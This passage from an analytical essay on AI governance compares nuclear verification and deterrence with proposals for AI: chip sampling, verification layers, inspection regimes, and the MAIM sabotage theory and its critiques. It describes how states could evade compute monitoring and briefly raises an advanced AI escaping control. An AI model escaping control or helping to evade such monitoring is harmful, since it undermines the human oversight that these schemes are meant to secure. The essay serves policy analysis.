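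Given this history, Baker also suggests that states prepare by starting with a limited system whose rules they can easily tighten later. After Iraq, the IAEA quickly adopted changes that needed only a majority vote, while changes that needed national ratification took years longer and are still not universal. But gradual improvement worked partly because the early failures were survivable, since Iraq never got a bomb. If breakout is possible in AI, the first violation that inspectors miss could give the violator a decisive advantage.

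Little of this groundwork exists yet. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use on AI. She rated a shared database of public information highly feasible because researchers could build one without permission. She rated hardware inventories, which Baker's scheme needs from the start, low in feasibility because no institution has the power to demand them.

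Baker argues that states once coped with problems about as hard as these, so they could do so again. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and presents Baker's as a counterpoint to scepticism about verification. She finds that the analogy can provide concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even though the technologies differ. But nobody can tell from history what would have happened under other conditions, and the nuclear age is a single case.

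The lesson of Iraq applies fairly well to AI, because inspectors who check only what a state reports will miss what it leaves out, whatever the technology. The claim that secrecy is manageable applies less easily, because it depends on data centres resembling nuclear sites in the relevant ways, and Baker himself is unsure whether they do.

### What random sampling can catch

Inspectors could check a large stock of chips by examining a small random sample. Suppose a state has declared a million AI chips and has tampered with 1% of them, perhaps to disable their logs. The chance that 230 randomly chosen chips include none of the tampered ones is 0.99^230, or about 10%, so checking 230 chips gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Baker reports that the IAEA uses 90% as its standard for detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities.

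The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that the state has tampered with, and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If the state had tampered with 1% of ten million chips, the same 230 checks would be enough.

| Share of chips tampered with | Bad chips in a stock of one million | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 22 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 230 |
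| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 23,025 |

These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a bad chip. If inspectors recognise only half of them, 230 checks give a 68% chance of detection, and inspectors need 460 to get back to 90%. Annual visits could also miss a training run of several months between them, unless the chips kept reliable records of what they had done.

Sampling declared chips cannot detect chips at an undeclared site. If the same state keeps another 50,000 chips in a building it has not reported, inspectors have no chance of picking one of them, even if they examine all million declared chips. The 90% chance of detection applies only to cheating with declared chips, and a state that knows this will hide its chips elsewhere, as Iraq hid its weapons programme.

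Sampling can help find hidden chips only if someone has a register of every chip made. Inspectors could then choose 230 serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. A state that had moved 50,000 registered chips to a secret building would almost certainly be missing at least one of them.

Baker's scheme would monitor chips from the factory to their destruction. This may be easier than tracking uranium, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. But a secret enrichment plant scatters uranium particles that inspectors can find, and Baker knows of no equivalent trace from a secret data centre. The scheme would look for secret data centres using satellites, purchasing records, informants and inspections of suspect buildings. Governments would also have to trace the chips already in circulation, and any they missed would go unmonitored.

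### Which methods are ready

By 2025 Baker was working with a larger team on the technical side of the problem. They drew on 18 expert interviews and described six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so the others would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips certify what work they have done | Probably easy to evade without more research |
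| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Probably easy to evade without more research |
| Analog sensors | Meters show whether power use fits the declared work | Probably easy to evade without more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
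| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking reveal violations | Usable with little preparation |

Security features inside the chips would reveal the most, but they have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips that the other country's companies might have designed. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because the two governments could vet them jointly and attach them to existing chips. But inspectors would have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which leaves a margin of error that a cheat could exploit.

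The other three layers depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and the group can shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own government, and a government that is cheating is unlikely to provide it.

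Of the six verification layers, national intelligence depends least on the other side's cooperation, so it is available under tacit restraint as well as under a treaty. A formal agreement would add most through the other five, but three of those do not yet work reliably.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report from the same month, is more optimistic. It concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install simple verification hardware in data centres and build another centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing secrets. The report is much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

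### Who inspects, and who lets them in

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates IAEA verification from verification under the superpower treaties, though AI proposals often treat the two as the same thing. The IAEA checks activity within a state, to establish that a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms control, each state judges whether the other is keeping to limits both have accepted.

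Part of Baker's case is weaker for an AI agreement between the United States and China. The 90% standard and the Additional Protocol come from a system that states without nuclear weapons accepted from an international body. The nonproliferation treaty never required either country to accept the same inspections. When the IAEA finds a serious violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. New START is the closer precedent for such an agreement.

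At a 2026 workshop of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties (*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international body 47% of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses that protected national technical means from interference were in two-party treaties.

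The three researchers favour a new international body for AI, with continuous monitoring and inspections when something looks wrong. They expect it to have trouble recruiting, since an IAEA inspector earns about $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer may earn several times that. It would also have to keep revising its procedures as AI changed. For a deal between Washington and Beijing alone, they infer from their data that the two governments would probably inspect each other. That would put each country's officials in the other's data centres, where fears of espionage would be greatest.

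Governments do not consistently apply the strictest verification to the most dangerous weapons. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than the rest, but the ban on biological weapons scored only 19, below the 36 for the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. START I and its successor New START scored highest, at 59 and 57.

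Wan and colleagues find that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The US–Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had the incentive and the ability to demand strict checks on each other. The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose, and they measure what a treaty provides for, which may be very different from what happens. New START's inspections stopped despite its high score. For AI, the researchers expect reporting requirements to be easier to achieve than deep access to models and training data.

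Panda and McKeon similarly argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. They still want technical experts to prepare now, in case the politics change. *Verification for International AI Governance* goes further and argues that technical investment can itself make agreements more acceptable by reducing their cost and the security concerns they raise.

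The Cold War provides some support for both the view that verification depends on technology and the view that it depends on political consent. SALT I, signed in 1972, relied on satellites. Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty worked mostly by counting and measuring, which they could have done just as well in 1972 if Moscow had let them in. AI inspectors would also need the consent of those they inspect, as well as technical methods that engineers have not yet perfected.

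## Does mutual deterrence carry over from nuclear weapons to AI?

A government that cannot get inspectors into a rival's data centres can still threaten to disable those data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built the theory of MAIM on that threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They think the first state to have superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might find ways around its rivals' nuclear forces and dominate those rivals.

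### Deterrence by sabotage

The argument is that a state behind in developing superintelligence has a reason to stop its rival's project before it is finished. If the rival succeeds and keeps control of the superintelligence, the trailing state is at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. The leading state, knowing that its rival has this reason to intervene, has a reason not to start. The trailing state's possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open sabotage, physical attack and finally wider hostilities.

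Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that this situation already exists. Large data centres are conspicuous and hard to defend. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. They write that the threat of sabotage stabilises relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations", since states only have to recognise the position they are in. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, that nobody could verify the pause, and that states would break a treaty not backed by force.

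So MAIM begins as tacit restraint, but *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes adding formal arrangements. It cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other, and suggests similar "formal understandings" not to fortify data centres. It also calls for rivals to state how they would respond at each stage of escalation, build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from extremists. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Eventually AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complies. A later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), explains that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. This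 is close to Schelling's account of poison gas, in which a threat enforced a written rule.

A state's ability to sabotage a rival's AI project deters the rival only if the rival expects the state to use it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that governments currently regard training AI as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable, and that these attitudes would have to change for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that spies and military hackers need little justification to prepare against a rival's technology.

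The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that states would act against a rival's AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites American discussion in the early 1960s of crippling China's nuclear programme as a sign that leaders consider preventive attack when a rival is rising. But Washington did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States had also let the Soviet Union end its nuclear monopoly in 1949. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

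### Judging a rival's progress

New START limited weapons that inspectors could count. Intelligence agencies can try to count a rival's chips and data centres too, but the total may be a poor measure of how close the rival is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on comparable models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

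Hendrycks and his co-authors are more confident in chips as a measure of AI capability. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Their chart covers roughly a thousandfold range of computing power, so the correlation helps to distinguish a superpower's project from a terrorist group's, which is how they use it. It is much less useful for telling which of two superpowers with similar resources is ahead.

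Under MAIM, either a false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistook this for a bid for dominance, the United States might sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If American spies instead missed an important new model design, the threat of sabotage would be useless because Washington wouldn't know when to carry it out. Arnold also thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, since American companies have lax security and Chinese companies work closely with a secretive state. Deterrence might therefore restrain Washington more than Beijing.

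In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman compares detecting the first superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic bomb. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the secret 1949 test on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe the evidence until they saw corroborating intelligence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. Governments may not agree on what they are looking for, and they could be slow to recognize that it has been reached.

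In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to control depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, monitors have to look more closely to catch cheating, and if the technology is also deeply embedded, a close look exposes more unrelated secrets. A technology with both features leaves states little room for a deal. AI seems to have both, because the same chips can run a chatbot or a weapons programme, and the companies that own them serve much of the economy.

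Arnold raises a further problem with spying on an AI project, which is that information showing how far a rival has got may also help the spying state catch up. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a model is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be right, but the narrower gap is unlikely to reassure the state whose model was stolen.

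Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the danger. They have a point that the problem does not originate with MAIM. But states need better intelligence about their rivals under MAIM than in an ordinary race, because they must use it to decide whether to attack.

### How much warning there would be

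Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine one AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a state that started such a process could turn a small lead into permanent dominance.

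David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put it at months to years, which they consider plenty of time. If a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, they say, states could use better transparency to set an earlier red line. Months may be less comfortable than they suggest, because in that time an intelligence agency has to notice the recursion and convince its leaders, who then have to warn the rival and decide what to do if the warning fails.

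The best measurements of recent progress point towards less warning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every 3.6 months. That implies growth over a year of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

At that rate, a project that stayed hidden for six months could handle tasks about three times as long by the time a rival discovered it. However, these are largely software tasks, and METR does not measure strategic power. A model's owner does not gain power in proportion to the length of the tasks the model can finish.

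Wildeford and Delaney question whether any state would get far enough ahead to dominate. At the time, they thought China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The defender of MAIM in the comments replies that the same gap in time becomes a bigger gap in capability when progress speeds up. METR's figures illustrate this. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, so a six-month lead meant tasks about 1.8 times as long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.2 times as long.

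A lead in AI might still take a long time to turn into power. Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that general technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them often mattered more than inventing them. The atomic bomb showed its power immediately. Rivals would have time to respond to a breakthrough if AI spreads as electricity did, but not if superintelligence can quickly design decisive weapons. In that case, they would detect the breakthrough too late, as in the earlier breakout example. Nobody has yet observed fully recursive AI self-improvement, so the evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

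### Why the incentive to strike first differs

Under MAD, a state that strikes first still faces destruction by the missiles it failed to hit. MAIM instead relies on sabotage that is itself a first strike, because a state carries it out before suffering any harm. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that they think make MAD work. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. Defenders of MAIM have answers to most of these points.

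| Condition behind MAD | Objection to MAIM | Defenders' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | AI progresses gradually, with no equivalent of a missile launch | A recursion is a usable line, and some ambiguity can help |
| Visible attacks | States could hide AI projects or misjudge their danger | Frontier projects are large and poorly protected at present |
| Known attackers | AI attacks may be hard to trace | Sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
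| Forces that survive a first strike | An AI attack might prevent retaliation | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation that works | Sabotage may fail, or the victim may rebuild | Current projects are highly vulnerable to sabotage |
| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI might escape control | That danger gives rivals another reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding | States do not yet accept MAIM's logic | Norms will adapt as the stakes become clear |

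The replies about retaliation are only partly convincing. MAIM does not require the saboteur to retaliate, but the victim might. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then decide that sabotage was too risky. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings about attacks on critical infrastructure in defense of MAIM. They argue that a threat can work without a precise red line, since no rival has taken down the US power grid. But this is weak evidence, because rivals may have had little to gain from such an attack. If the American threat does work, it could also protect an American AI project from sabotage.

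Red lines raise Schelling's problem of differences in degree. A company could approach even a seemingly clear line, such as "no human involvement in AI research", gradually by handing over one part of the work to AI at a time. A rival would struggle to tell from outside when the company had crossed the line.

Another objection is that the prospect of an enormous reward from superintelligence could tempt a state to move first. According to *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, that prospect could upset the Nash equilibrium of MAD, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

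Some invented numbers make this clearer. Let holding back be worth 0, successful dominance be worth W, and an attempt that rivals sabotage cost C. If the chance of successful sabotage is s, a bid for dominance is worth

(1 − s)W − sC.

If W is 100 and C is 10, the bid has a positive value unless s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, is at least 91%. If W is 1,000, that threshold rises to 99%. Few governments could promise such a high success rate for an attack they had never tried.

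Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make a related argument in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state's loss from halting a project would be "essentially the same" as from suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses the project either way. In the example, C is then zero, so a bid for dominance is worthwhile at any chance of sabotage below 100%.

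Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Escalating threats would push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. If the rival kept going, other states would learn how serious it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe that in practice no state would continue despite such a response. Threats against targets outside the AI project would raise C and so strengthen deterrence, but they would also raise the risk of a wider war.

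The example also assumes that a successful project leaves its owner in control. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control. A leader who agreed would see far less value in trying, with or without a threat from abroad. But they fear that a leader desperate not to fall behind would take the risk.

MAD and MAIM also leave different things vulnerable. The superpowers left their cities vulnerable but took great care to protect their weapons, especially on submarines, so neither side had to fire early for fear of losing them. MAIM leaves the AI projects themselves vulnerable. A state that expects sabotage may therefore rush its own project or attack its rival's first. Arnold describes how these fears could reinforce each other, with each side fearing attack because it thinks the other fears attack too.

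Two of RAND's critics of MAIM have since proposed alternatives closer to the Cold War practice of protecting weapons from attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience would reduce the pressure to strike first, but a project that can survive sabotage is harder to stop if its owner seeks dominance.

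### Why the same objections both help and hurt a treaty

If states cannot tell what their rivals are doing, threats alone are a poor basis for restraint, which strengthens the case for inspection. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that verification would make MAIM more stable, but they see deterrence as the way to achieve it, since states are unlikely to open their data centres without strong pressure. Yet Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that the features which make AI hard to monitor from outside also make states reluctant to let inspectors in. Arnold adds that the AI inspectors proposed for MAIM do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

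A treaty backed by force still faces the difficulty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. MAIM involves no treaty but depends on much the same assumption.

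A treaty has the advantage that negotiators can choose to limit something inspectors can check. Chip inspectors of the kind Baker studied would not have to judge how close a country was to superintelligence. But the limit could stop mattering. SALT I capped launchers, and both sides added warheads. A cap on computing power could similarly lose its value if companies learned to train equally capable models with less. Fast progress would make this happen sooner and leave governments less time to renegotiate.

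Inspections that are too weak to enforce a cap might still prevent a mistaken attack. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find it hard to ignore worst cases when a technology could have grave consequences, and they see good verification as a way to avoid planning around those cases. In Arnold's example of the cloud computing service, inspectors could visit the declared data centres and show Washington that the chips were doing ordinary work. They could not rule out a secret project elsewhere, so such inspections help more against false alarms than against breakout.

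Other critics think the nuclear comparison itself misleads policymakers. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to serve as a basis for policy. Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who set out their own doubts in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, are more selective in their criticism. Panda and McKeon consider verification one area where the analogy helps. But in the 2026 podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic governance matters for both tacit and formal restraint because private companies run most of the leading projects. Washington cannot credibly promise Beijing that no American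 company will start a recursion unless it has some way to detect and stop one that does.
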